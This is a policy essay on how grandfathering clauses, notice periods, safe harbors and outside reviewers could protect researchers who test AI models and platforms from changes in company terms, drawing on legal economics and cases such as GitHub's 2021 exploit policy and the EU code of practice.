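Evaluators who sign a contract with a lab know the main terms before they start, but most other researchers work under general terms that the company can change during a study. Grandfathering would let a study continue through publication under the rules in place when it began, even if those rules later change. The term is most often used for laws, such as a new building code that exempts existing houses.

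Grandfathering can protect researchers in three ways. It can prevent the company from suing, suspending or reporting them for a test that its rules allowed at the time. It can let them keep using the model or data on the old terms until they finish. It can also prevent the company from using a new rule to keep their results private. A company can respect one of these protections and ignore the others. Twitter's 2023 paywall, for example, did not punish anyone for past research, but it ended researchers' access.

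### What each protection is worth

In the earlier model, doing a study lowers the researcher's payoff by c = 4, publication raises it by b = 10, and trouble with the company, which has probability q, lowers it by a further L = 20. The table shows what each protection adds and when the researcher would still prefer the safer open-weight study, which is worth 3.

| Protection | Value of the study at q = 0.25 | Worth starting if q is below | Better than the open-weight study if q is below |
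|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Access and publication only | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Freedom from punishment only | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All three | 6 | any value | any value |

The table combines access and publication because a researcher needs both to gain b. Freedom from punishment is worth more here because L is twice as large as b. Access and publication would matter more to a researcher who has little to lose from a suspension but has spent years on one data set.

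Grandfathering protects researchers only from changes to the rules. Suppose q is 0.25, made up of a 0.15 chance that the company changes a rule and a 0.10 chance that it interprets an existing rule against the researcher. Full protection from changes lowers q to 0.10, which makes the study worth 3, the same as the open-weight one. To make the study worth more than that, a company with vague rules would also have to clarify them.

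### The economic case against exemptions

The legal economist Louis Kaplow is the best-known critic of protecting people from changes in the law. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argues that uncertainty about what a government will do resembles other business risks, which markets usually handle better than government relief does. In *Transition Policy* (2003), he compares such protection to flood relief. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. Similarly, a manufacturer who expects an exemption from any future ban will invest too much in a product that may turn out to be harmful. Without the exemption, the possibility of a ban makes the manufacturer more careful.

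Suppose users complain about scripts that collect their profile photos, and a ban looks likely. Researchers who expect the ban to cover existing projects will design their studies without photos, which preserves users' privacy even before the ban. Those who expect existing projects to be exempt may collect all the photos they can while the old rule lasts.

Kaplow points out that his argument depends on the new rule being a good one. If a reform is harmful, relief that weakens it is beneficial. A company might ban a type of test because the results embarrass it, and researchers who expected the ban would drop useful studies early. Kaplow doubts that a government could offer relief only from its bad reforms, since a government that could recognize them would presumably not adopt them. A company is no better placed to judge its own rules, and it does not aim to maximize public welfare.

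He also rejects the common argument that people deserve protection because they relied on the old rules. He considers it circular, because people can expect protection only where it is already the custom. Someone who accepted terms that the company may change at any time can hardly claim to have expected them to stay the same. The case for protecting researchers therefore has to rest on the effects of protection.

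### When an exemption is worthwhile

Steven Shavell is more favorable to grandfathering than Kaplow. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), he reasons that people who complied with the old rule have already reduced the risk, so a new rule brings only an additional benefit but may cost them a lot.

In his example, a company already owns a safety device that leaves a 7% risk of an accident that would do $700,000 of harm. A new device would cut the risk to 5% for $20,000. Replacing the old device would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm, so the company should keep it, although a newcomer with no device should buy the new one. If the accident would do $900,000 of harm and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4%, replacement would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, so companies with the old device should buy the new one too.

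A similar calculation works for research. Suppose a lab requires jailbreak tests to run in a closed environment, to make leaks of harmful output less likely. Researchers planning a new study can adapt with almost no extra work, but those in the eighth month of a study would have to repeat their tests, a loss of 5 in the model's units. If the rule lowers the chance of a leak by one percentage point, it is worth imposing on the older study only if a leak would do more than 500 units of harm.

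Shavell's reasoning applies only to precautions that last. He sees no reason to exempt people from a new rule on something they can easily change, such as how fast they drive. For researchers, lasting investments include a half-finished data set, an ethics board's approval of a particular design, and code written for one API. A new rule about encrypting stored answers or limiting requests per hour could apply to every study immediately, unless it changed what the study measured.

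Legal change can discourage people from starting new activities, but Shavell argues that some of this discouragement is welcome. People who comply with a legal standard don't pay for the harm their activity still causes, so too many people take up dangerous activities. This is a fair point about polluting factories, but it fits research less well, because publishing a flaw helps many people who never pay the researcher. There are probably already too few studies that look for flaws, so discouraging them does more damage than discouraging factories.

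Shavell replies that critics like Kaplow do not distinguish between two kinds of law. If the law makes people pay for the harm they cause, they will weigh the costs of changing themselves, and exempting them only makes them careless. If the law requires particular precautions, a sensible regulator will exempt people whenever making them change would cost more than it gains. Company terms are closer to the second kind because they mostly list what users may and may not do. But a regulator who follows Shavell's advice considers the burden on the people who have to change, and a company has little reason to consider the burden on a doctoral student.

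### Existing protection against retroactive changes

HackerOne's principle that a company may not remove a safe harbor retroactively comes closest to grandfathering for researchers. HackerOne's 2022 guidance already included this principle, with an exception for clear evidence of bad faith. In the current version, HackerOne explains that researchers should not have to fear losing protection because of a later disagreement. It also advises companies against making protection depend on terms that researchers accept when they submit a report, since that leaves it unclear whether their earlier tests are protected. Once a company adopts the AI version of the safe harbor, only HackerOne staff can disable it.

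These principles are only guidance and concern legal action, so a company that followed them could still close the researcher's account or end access to the model.

American contract law protects people against some changes they did not know about. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendments Unilaterally Posted to Website* (Kim, 2007) describes the case of Joe Douglas, who had bought long-distance telephone service from AOL. Talk America took over the service and posted a new contract on its website that added charges, banned class actions and required arbitration of disputes. Douglas paid automatically by credit card, so he had no reason to visit the site. When he sued, Talk America tried to enforce the arbitration clause.

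In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court*, the federal appeals court for the western states refused to enforce a revised contract against a customer who had not heard about the revision. The judges reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer until the customer accepts it, and customers cannot accept an offer they do not know about. They added that customers have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis", because they would have to compare every word of the posted contract with the old one. No federal appeals court had decided this question before.

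A researcher could use *Douglas* against a company that changed its terms by editing a web page and then accused the researcher of breaking the new version. The decision doesn't help anyone who received an email about the change, however short the notice. FindLaw's *The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Rightly Holds That* (2007) criticized the court for not discussing what type of notice is adequate. It is also uncertain how the decision applies to contracts like SpaceXSI's, in which users agree beforehand that a new date at the top of the page is enough notice. Even if the old terms still apply, they normally let the company end the service.

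The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) goes further but protects a different group: businesses that sell to consumers through online platforms such as marketplaces, app stores and social media. Platforms must give these businesses at least 15 days' notice of a change in terms, and more if the businesses need longer to adapt their products. A change made without this notice is void. Article 8 bars retroactive changes unless the law requires them or they benefit the business. A platform that suspends a business must give its reasons.

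The regulation defines a business user as someone who offers goods or services to consumers through the platform, so it does not cover researchers when they collect posts or test a chatbot. If a university team sold a deepfake detector in an app store, the regulation would cover the store's terms for the app, but not the terms of the AI models the team used to build it.

Even this protection may disappear, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the reason was that the Digital Services Act had made parts of the regulation redundant. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act borrows the regulation's definitions and would have to change first.

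The member states agreed on their position on the package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but still had to negotiate with Parliament. Two weeks earlier, Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were far apart. The regulation remains in force in the meantime.

### A model clause

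None of these versions guarantees a researcher continued access or the right to publish. A platform or lab could add a clause like this to its terms:

1. We will not sue, suspend or report anyone for a test that our rules allowed on the day of the test, unless the law requires us to report it.
2. A study has begun when the researcher has told us its question, methods and end date, and has either an ethics board's approval or some data. All this must happen before we announce a change.
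3. A study that has begun may continue under the old rules and prices until its stated end date, but for no more than 12 months after the change. We will add six months if a journal asks for further tests.
4. Researchers may publish the results of permitted tests under the publication rules that applied when the study began.
5. If a study takes up a new question or a riskier kind of test, our current rules apply to the new part.
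6. If a study could cause serious harm, we may stop the dangerous part at once. We will give written reasons, offer a safer way to finish if there is one, and otherwise refund the researcher's costs. An outside reviewer will settle any dispute within 30 days. Points 1 and 4 still apply, but we may ask researchers to withhold details that would help an attacker.

Point 1 does not require registration, because many people find flaws by accident or in an afternoon. Points 3 and 4 require a study to have begun, and the definition of "begun" follows the law on buildings. Shavell quotes a Massachusetts statute that exempts buildings and land uses "lawfully begun", and permits issued, before the first public notice of a hearing on a new zoning rule. An ethics board's approval is a study's closest equivalent to a building permit. Requiring researchers to have collected half of their data would exclude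 those who had spent a year preparing, while accepting a mere idea would include almost everyone.

The cutoff is the date the new rule is announced, not the date it takes effect. OpenAI announced its latest policy revision 30 days before it took effect, which would have given researchers enough time to start a study just to qualify for the old rules. Kaplow warns that people may rush to invest in this way when a reform combines a delay with an exemption for existing work.

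Twelve months is a compromise. It is much longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises before it retires a model, and long enough to finish collecting data for most studies that are well under way. But an exemption with no end date can last for decades. Shavell gives the example of power plants built before 1970, which Congress exempted indefinitely from the strictest clean air standards. When he wrote, almost four decades later, many were still running and produced most of the air pollution from American power plants.

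### The clause applied to earlier cases

Under point 3, researchers using Twitter's free academic access in early 2023 could have kept it until early 2024, probably long enough for many of the cancelled projects to complete a data set. Monitoring projects without an end date would have gained only a year. The clause would not have stopped Twitter from demanding that researchers delete the tweets they had collected, because the old contract already required them to, and grandfathering preserves the old rules, including bad ones that the company has seldom enforced.

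In the Voatz case, point 1 would have protected the student even though the company later narrowed its safe harbor. But Voatz said the law required it to report the attempted intrusion to the state. If so, the exception in point 1 would have applied, and the FBI might still have investigated the student.

Grandfathering could not have helped Finisterre in his dispute with DJI, because DJI had not written any rules that he could ask it to keep applying to him. Grandfathering also could not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026, because a company's promise to its customers does not bind a government.

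The stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced in July is a harder test. A registered study of how well Fable 5 writes proofs of concept could have claimed the old settings for up to 12 months. Labs can run two settings at once, since they already give vetted users fewer safeguards. Anthropic could have invoked point 6, but it had itself considered the finding behind the government's order minor, and an outside reviewer might have agreed with the researcher. Anthropic would then have had to choose between breaking its promise and risking another order. A company that deals with such a government would probably want an exception for safeguards that officials request, and that exception would weaken the clause most for security researchers.

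Point 3 does not require a company to keep a retired model running. OpenAI promised to keep Codex running for researchers, but doing so costs money and gives an advantage to the users who keep access. Kaplow notes that an exemption can leave its holders better off than before, because it shields them from new competitors. If only registered teams can use an old model, nobody else can publish new results about it or check their work. A company that keeps a model for existing studies should therefore open it to teams that want to replicate those studies.

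### Sham projects

The most obvious way to abuse the clause is to register a project nobody intends to carry out, in case the rules tighten. Shavell expects exemptions to have this kind of effect, since in his model a firm may enter a harmful business earlier than it otherwise would to qualify for the old rules.

A sham project would gain little, because the clause only extends permissions that every user had before the announcement. An attacker who registers a fake study gets at most 12 to 18 more months under the old rules, and loses whatever remains of that time as soon as the company uses point 6. The attacker must also register before knowing that a change is coming and give the company a name and a description to check. Someone with criminal plans would usually find it easier to act while the old rule applies to everyone, or to run an open-weight model.

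Honest researchers are more likely to abuse the clause by registering every study they might do someday. Requiring data or an ethics board's approval limits this, and a company could also let protection lapse after three months without any tests. But registration should not depend on the company's approval, because the company could then refuse to protect the studies it liked least. Researchers outside universities often have no ethics board, but they could still qualify by collecting some data.

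### Dangerous work

A more serious objection is that a company might discover that an old rule was dangerous but be unable to withdraw it from the people using it. Building law handles the same problem with exceptions. An existing house may stay closer to the road than a new rule allows, but Shavell cites court decisions that made owners of existing property connect to a new sewer or put up safety fences. These measures cost little compared with the harm they prevented. Point 6 follows the same principle.

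A company could abuse point 6 by describing embarrassing research as dangerous. The outside reviewer would help only if the company did not have sole control over who was chosen. Point 4 still applies, so the company cannot use an emergency to suppress results the researcher already has, except for details useful to attackers.

Refunding costs when the company stops a study also fits Kaplow's analysis. He regards grandfathering as worse than compensation when a product is harmful, because grandfathering lets the old producers continue. In the model, suppose the researcher is safe from punishment and gets c back if the company stops the study. The study is then worth 6 − 6q, which is positive unless the company is certain to stop it, so the researcher will start and the company can still end the dangerous work. Kaplow's objection to relief still applies, since researchers who always recover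 their costs have less reason to avoid topics that a company will probably ban. If the company refunds only half the costs, the study is worth starting when q is below 0.75, which leaves researchers some reason to be careful.

A company could easily refund the usage fees for a test of its commercial model. It would be far less willing to pay a research assistant's salary for a year, so a refund would cover only part of c in studies that depend on a lot of human work.

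A company might also respond to the clause by writing stricter rules from the start, because it could not quickly withdraw a generous rule from everyone. The time limit and point 6 reduce this risk but do not remove it. But the clause would also make some changes easier for companies. Kaplow observes that compensation can reduce political opposition to a government's plans. The researchers who protested against Twitter's paywall were worried partly about projects already under way. If those projects had been safe, the company would have faced less resistance to a price that still kept out later researchers.

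## Promises made in advance about future changes

Grandfathering clauses, notice periods and safe harbors help researchers only if the company honors them, and the company will be most tempted to drop them just when researchers need them.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using patents as one example. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invent things. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it, so a government that reconsiders its policy every year has a reason to cancel the patent, even if it was sincere when it made the promise. Inventors foresee this and invent less. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the choice that was best before other people acted is no longer best afterwards.

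An AI lab that welcomes outside testing is in a similar position. Suppose a year of outside tests is worth 5 to the lab, and each year there is a one in four chance of a scandal, such as newspapers reporting a jailbreak that a researcher published. Restricting research after a scandal would spare the lab 3 in bad publicity, and the lab would keep the benefit of the tests already done, so a lab that waits until then to decide will restrict. Researchers who expect this put q at 0.25 in the earlier model, so none of them starts and the lab gets nothing. If the lab could bind itself to stay open, it would gain 5 every year and lose 3 in one year out of four, an average gain of 4.25 a year.

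The lab in this example will keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 3 units. But if misuse of the model could cause 300 units of harm, almost everyone would want the lab to act, even if that meant breaking its promise. The penalty should therefore be large when the lab breaks its promise over an embarrassment and small when it does so in a real emergency.

### What makes breaking a promise expensive

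Publicity can get a policy changed within days. Anthropic replaced its hidden limit on Fable 5 the day after the protests began, and OpenAI partly reversed the closure of Codex. But both companies had many customers who noticed. Publicity did much less for Reid Southen, an artist whose account Midjourney kept suspending.

Contracts protect researchers less than they appear to, because the company writes the terms. X and xAI, for example, cap their liability, so even a researcher who won in court might recover little more than a subscription fee.

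A third party can punish a company that a lone researcher cannot, as HackerOne did in 2020 when it dropped Voatz. But HackerOne earns money from companies, so it can't afford to drop many.

Promises backed by law are the hardest to escape, but enforcement is often the slowest. The European Commission fined X for obstructing researchers almost three years after the paywall went up. Governments can also go back on their own commitments. For example, a later attorney general can withdraw the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research.

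### GitHub rewrites its rule on exploit code

The best-documented case of a company consulting researchers on a rule began with a dispute over security research removed from GitHub. In early March 2021, Microsoft disclosed and patched a set of flaws in its Exchange email servers, known as ProxyLogon, which Chinese state-sponsored groups were already using to break in. A week later, a researcher used the patches to figure out how the flaws worked and posted a proof of concept on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft's security team removed it six hours after the upload, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). Many people in the industry protested that Microsoft had removed research on its own product from its own website.

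GitHub's policy at the time banned anything that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits". Read literally, this covered Metasploit, a widely used kit for testing systems against known attacks, but GitHub hosted it anyway. GitHub enforced the rule loosely, so researchers could not have predicted the removal from either its wording or its enforcement.

On April 29 GitHub published a draft of a new rule as a pull request, a proposed edit that anyone can comment on line by line. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, by GitHub's chief security officer (Hanley, 2021), invited comments until June 1. A copy of the discussion survives under the name of the employee who opened the pull request (vollmera, 2021).

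The draft banned exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". Commenters asked who would decide what counted as harm. One cited mimikatz, a tool that extracts Windows passwords, which had helped to fix weaknesses in Windows and which attackers used every day. Others objected to a request that researchers name a security contact, because this could expose anonymous researchers to lawsuits. Several argued that removing published code mainly hurts defenders, since attackers already have copies.

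Hanley soon admitted that GitHub's attempt at clarity had "fallen short". GitHub revised the draft on May 3 and again on May 20, and adopted it on June 4.

| Point | Draft of April 29 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What GitHub bans | exploits or malware supporting active attacks that cause "harm" | direct support for unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms" |
| What harm means | no definition | overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss |
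| Tools that both attackers and defenders use | general support for research, with no explicit protection | explicitly allowed; GitHub assumes good intentions |
| When GitHub may restrict research code | if the code still poses a risk, people report abuse and maintainers are working on a fix | in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack that uses GitHub to distribute the code |
| How it restricts code | no details | usually by requiring a login; removal is a last resort |
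| Security contact | requested, in wording that many read as a requirement | recommended |
| Appeals | described in GitHub's general guidelines | also set out in the exploit policy |

The final text would have made the March removal much harder to justify. An exploit's usefulness to attackers is no longer enough to justify removing it. Attackers must also be using GitHub to distribute it. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) credits the comments for the main changes. One commenter who had accused GitHub of making itself the "arbiter of what is good and bad" later wrote that the response had "somewhat extinguished a fire".

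GitHub did not adopt all the changes that commenters requested. The security company Tenable wanted it to drop every clause that allowed restrictions on tools with defensive uses. Others asked it to restore code automatically once an attack subsided, publish figures on removals, and promise that any restriction would be short. GitHub promised only that restrictions would be "temporary where feasible".

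### How GitHub has applied the policy since

The sentence that bans support for attacks is the same in GitHub's acceptable use policy of September 2021 and in its 2026 version. GitHub also consulted the public on its deepfake rule in 2024, and *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) explicitly takes the exploit policy as its model. No contract required GitHub to consult the public, so it seems to have kept up the habit after the scandal that led to it.

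GitHub's enforcement is harder to judge. From early April 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published exploits for six Windows flaws without warning Microsoft first. GitHub banned the researcher's account around May 23, and GitLab, a rival site the researcher had moved to, suspended their account there a few days later, according to Notebookcheck (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* reported that GitHub gave no reason.

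GitHub may have had good grounds for the ban, since attackers were using three of the exploits and the researcher had threatened to see Microsoft's "bones" shattered. But the exploit policy provides for restricting one copy of the code, preferably behind a login, and GitHub closed the whole account. In 2021, a commenter had asked how the policy would treat this situation, a full exploit for an unpatched flaw. Another participant replied that publishing it would be acceptable unless its owner was supporting an attack, but added that this was a personal reading. GitHub did not explain the ban, so researchers still do not know how the policy treats such exploits.

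In *A shared responsibility* (2026), Microsoft complained that the disclosures "put our customers at unnecessary risk", and many researchers read the statement as a threat to sue. The Next Web reported that Katie Moussouris had described a chilling effect and that many researchers had responded with their own bad experiences of reporting flaws to Microsoft. These responses show anger, but not how many people stopped reporting. On June 1 Microsoft declared that it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research" (quoted in Windows Central, 2026). It reserved the right to work with the police when someone breaks the law and does real harm, which leaves room for dispute when criminals use a published exploit.

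The researcher, a former Microsoft employee, was still publishing exploits in September despite the bans, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*.

GitHub has also hidden accounts unrelated to exploits for unpatched flaws. Indicator reports that Roelof Temmingh, who created the investigation tool Maltego, was adding links to a page of resources for online investigators when the page and his account disappeared from public view without warning.

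Anyone GitHub restricts can appeal, but GitHub handles appeals internally. Its published reinstatement figures leave out malware cases, according to GitHub's *Appeals and other reinstatements*. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often it reverses a decision under the exploit policy.

### Notice periods and version histories

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently given the notice they promised before changing their usage policies. Anyone can easily check such a promise by comparing the date of the notice with the date the change took effect. The promise's value to a researcher depends on how long their study takes.

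Suppose a study takes 12 months and there is a 0.25 chance that the company will announce a damaging change during that time, equally likely in any month. One month's notice saves only studies in their last month, so q falls from 0.25 to about 0.23 and the study is still not worth starting. Six months' notice halves q to 0.125, which makes the study worth starting. With more than seven months' notice, it becomes better than the safer open-weight study. The usual 30 days' notice gives a business time to adjust its product but rarely gives a researcher time to finish a study.

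Version histories make a broken promise easier to prove, which brings worse publicity, but they do not prevent changes. GitHub keeps its policies in a public repository where anyone can see each edit and, in the 2021 case, the arguments about it. By contrast, one of the six AI companion services that Zhan and colleagues studied did not put an effective date on its terms of service, so a user who had not saved a copy could not tell whether the terms had changed. Two Chinese services, Xingye and Zhumengdao, did promise to tell users about major changes, usually through a message or banner in the app.

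### Locked settings, outside judges and expiry dates

A company can also make a promise inconvenient to withdraw. For example, a company that wants to switch off HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, or leave the older Gold Standard, has to ask the HackerOne employee who manages its account.

A company that wants to drop the safe harbor has to explain its request to HackerOne, which makes it harder to drop the protection in anger. But HackerOne does not promise to refuse, and a company could also close its programme and open another without the safe harbor. The AI version has existed only since January 2026, and HackerOne has published no record of companies asking to drop it.

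Another weakness of these promises is that the company decides whether a researcher has broken its rules. Outside judges address this problem. HackerOne advises companies and researchers to refer to common best practice if they disagree about what counts as good faith, but it does not appoint anyone to decide. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets users take a platform's decision to a certified outside body, but that body's ruling does not bind the platform.

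Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 and funds it through a trust. The company promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts but treats the board's policy advice as optional. When Meta loosened its hate speech rules in January 2025, the board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily. A similar board for researchers could restore a suspended account but could not stop a lab from changing its rules.

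When a rule has an expiry date, someone has to justify it again to keep it. If the rule is a permission, researchers lose it by default and have to ask for it again, as they do every three years with the copyright exemption for security research. If the rule is a restriction, it ends unless the company justifies renewing it.

Governments have put expiry dates on emergency powers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the FBI new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set some of them to expire in 2005. It renewed the most disputed ones several times before they expired in March 2020, more than 18 years after the act passed.

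### The European code and American proposals

The strongest written promise to people who test AI models is in a European code of practice. The code sets out one way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to meet their extra duties under the EU's AI Act. It is voluntary, was published on July 10, 2025, and has been approved by the Commission as an adequate way to comply, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

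The safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits companies that sign the code to having independent outsiders evaluate their models. The companies must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the findings.

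The ban on technical retaliation would presumably cover suspending an account, so the code combines the legal and technical safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues asked for. In return, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The company may not delay publication for more than 30 working days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing them would increase the danger.

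Technology's Legal Edge reports that there were discussions about removing the requirement for outside evaluation before the final version of the code made it mandatory. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two remaining exemptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

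The larger gap is that the code probably doesn't protect a student who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, because companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators. The ban on retaliation is also in the code, not in the AI Act itself, so a developer can decline to sign and try to show compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on these developers until August 2026, so there is hardly any record yet of how well they keep the promise.

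The United States has no federal law that does the same. The closest proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would have shielded researchers from lawsuits over collecting social media data if they followed privacy rules. Senators introduced it in 2022 and 2023, and it lapsed both times when the Congress ended. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would protect people who work for AI companies when they report dangers, but not outsiders who publish test results. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects employees. Any federal bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

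### When a lab has to act within hours

The most serious objection to all these promises is that misuse can spread much faster than any procedure. A lab that had to give 30 days' notice before blocking a dangerous jailbreak would give attackers 30 days to use it. The objection has grown stronger with the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The researcher who rebuilt the ProxyLogon exploit needed a week, and AI tools can now greatly shorten that kind of work. A lab also cannot list every emergency in advance, so a promise with a fixed set of exceptions will eventually leave out an important one.

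The need to stop an attack in progress is a good reason not to promise notice before every change in a safeguard, but it doesn't excuse most of the past changes that disrupted research. Twitter's paywall, the closure of CrowdTangle and DJI's late contract were not responses to such attacks. An emergency can justify blocking requests within hours, but not punishing a researcher for a test that the rules allowed at the time, so the first point of the model clause needs no emergency exception.

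### Testing an emergency exception

The usual compromise lets a company restrict access immediately if it announces the restriction, sets an end date and lets somebody review it. For example, a lab might announce publicly within a day which kind of request it has limited and since when. The restriction would end after 30 days unless an outside reviewer agreed to extend it.

A thirty-day emergency limit would fit the notice OpenAI already gives for changes to its usage policies. A lab that wanted to make the limit permanent could announce the new rule on the first day and consult on it while the limit was in force, so it could follow its procedure without leaving a gap for attackers.

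The earlier model gives an idea of what researchers would gain. Suppose emergency restrictions hit one study in four, nobody punishes the researcher, and a restriction with no end date ruins the study. A study is then worth 3.5. If four out of five restrictions end within 30 days, and a delay lowers the study's value by 1, the value rises to 5.3. It would be 6 with no restrictions, so the exception would reduce the promise's value only a little.

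GitHub's current exploit policy is close to this model. GitHub aims to contact the owner where possible, prefers requiring a login to removing content, and allows an appeal. But it sets no end date and appoints no outside reviewer, and the Nightmare Eclipse ban showed why these matter. A reviewer might well have upheld some restriction, given the attacks and the threats, but would have had to say which rule the researcher had broken. Naming the rule was especially important because the exposed flaws were in products made by GitHub's owner.

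Another incident shows that a platform can act quickly and review its decision later. In June 2026 Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware in them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. It restored some after review, but others might stay offline longer, according to Neowin's *Microsoft had to shut down 70+ GitHub repos after getting hacked*. However, Microsoft wanted its own code back, which gave it a reason to hurry that a platform lacks when the code belongs to a critic.

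An announcement could help attackers if it described exactly what the lab had blocked. A notice that names only the general category tells them little, because they find out anyway when their requests fail. Such a notice is more useful to honest researchers, who can then tell a temporary limit from a weakness of the model and record the limit in their results.

Companies could also abuse the exception by extending it repeatedly, as Congress did with the Patriot Act. A cap on extensions would help, as would a public count of the emergencies a company had declared and those the reviewer had ended early. The lab would have to trust the reviewer with confidential evidence of misuse, but a reviewer it could dismiss would be in the same weak position as METR at Anthropic. Several labs could instead fund a shared panel and appoint its members for fixed terms, so that no single lab could remove a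 member over an unwelcome ruling.

The exception works best for a sudden event, such as a jailbreak that spreads over a weekend. The rise in attacks since September has lasted for months, and a limit that ends after 30 days will not solve it. If a lab concludes that it must restrict security work permanently, it should change the ordinary rule, give notice, and allow time for existing studies to finish under controlled access.
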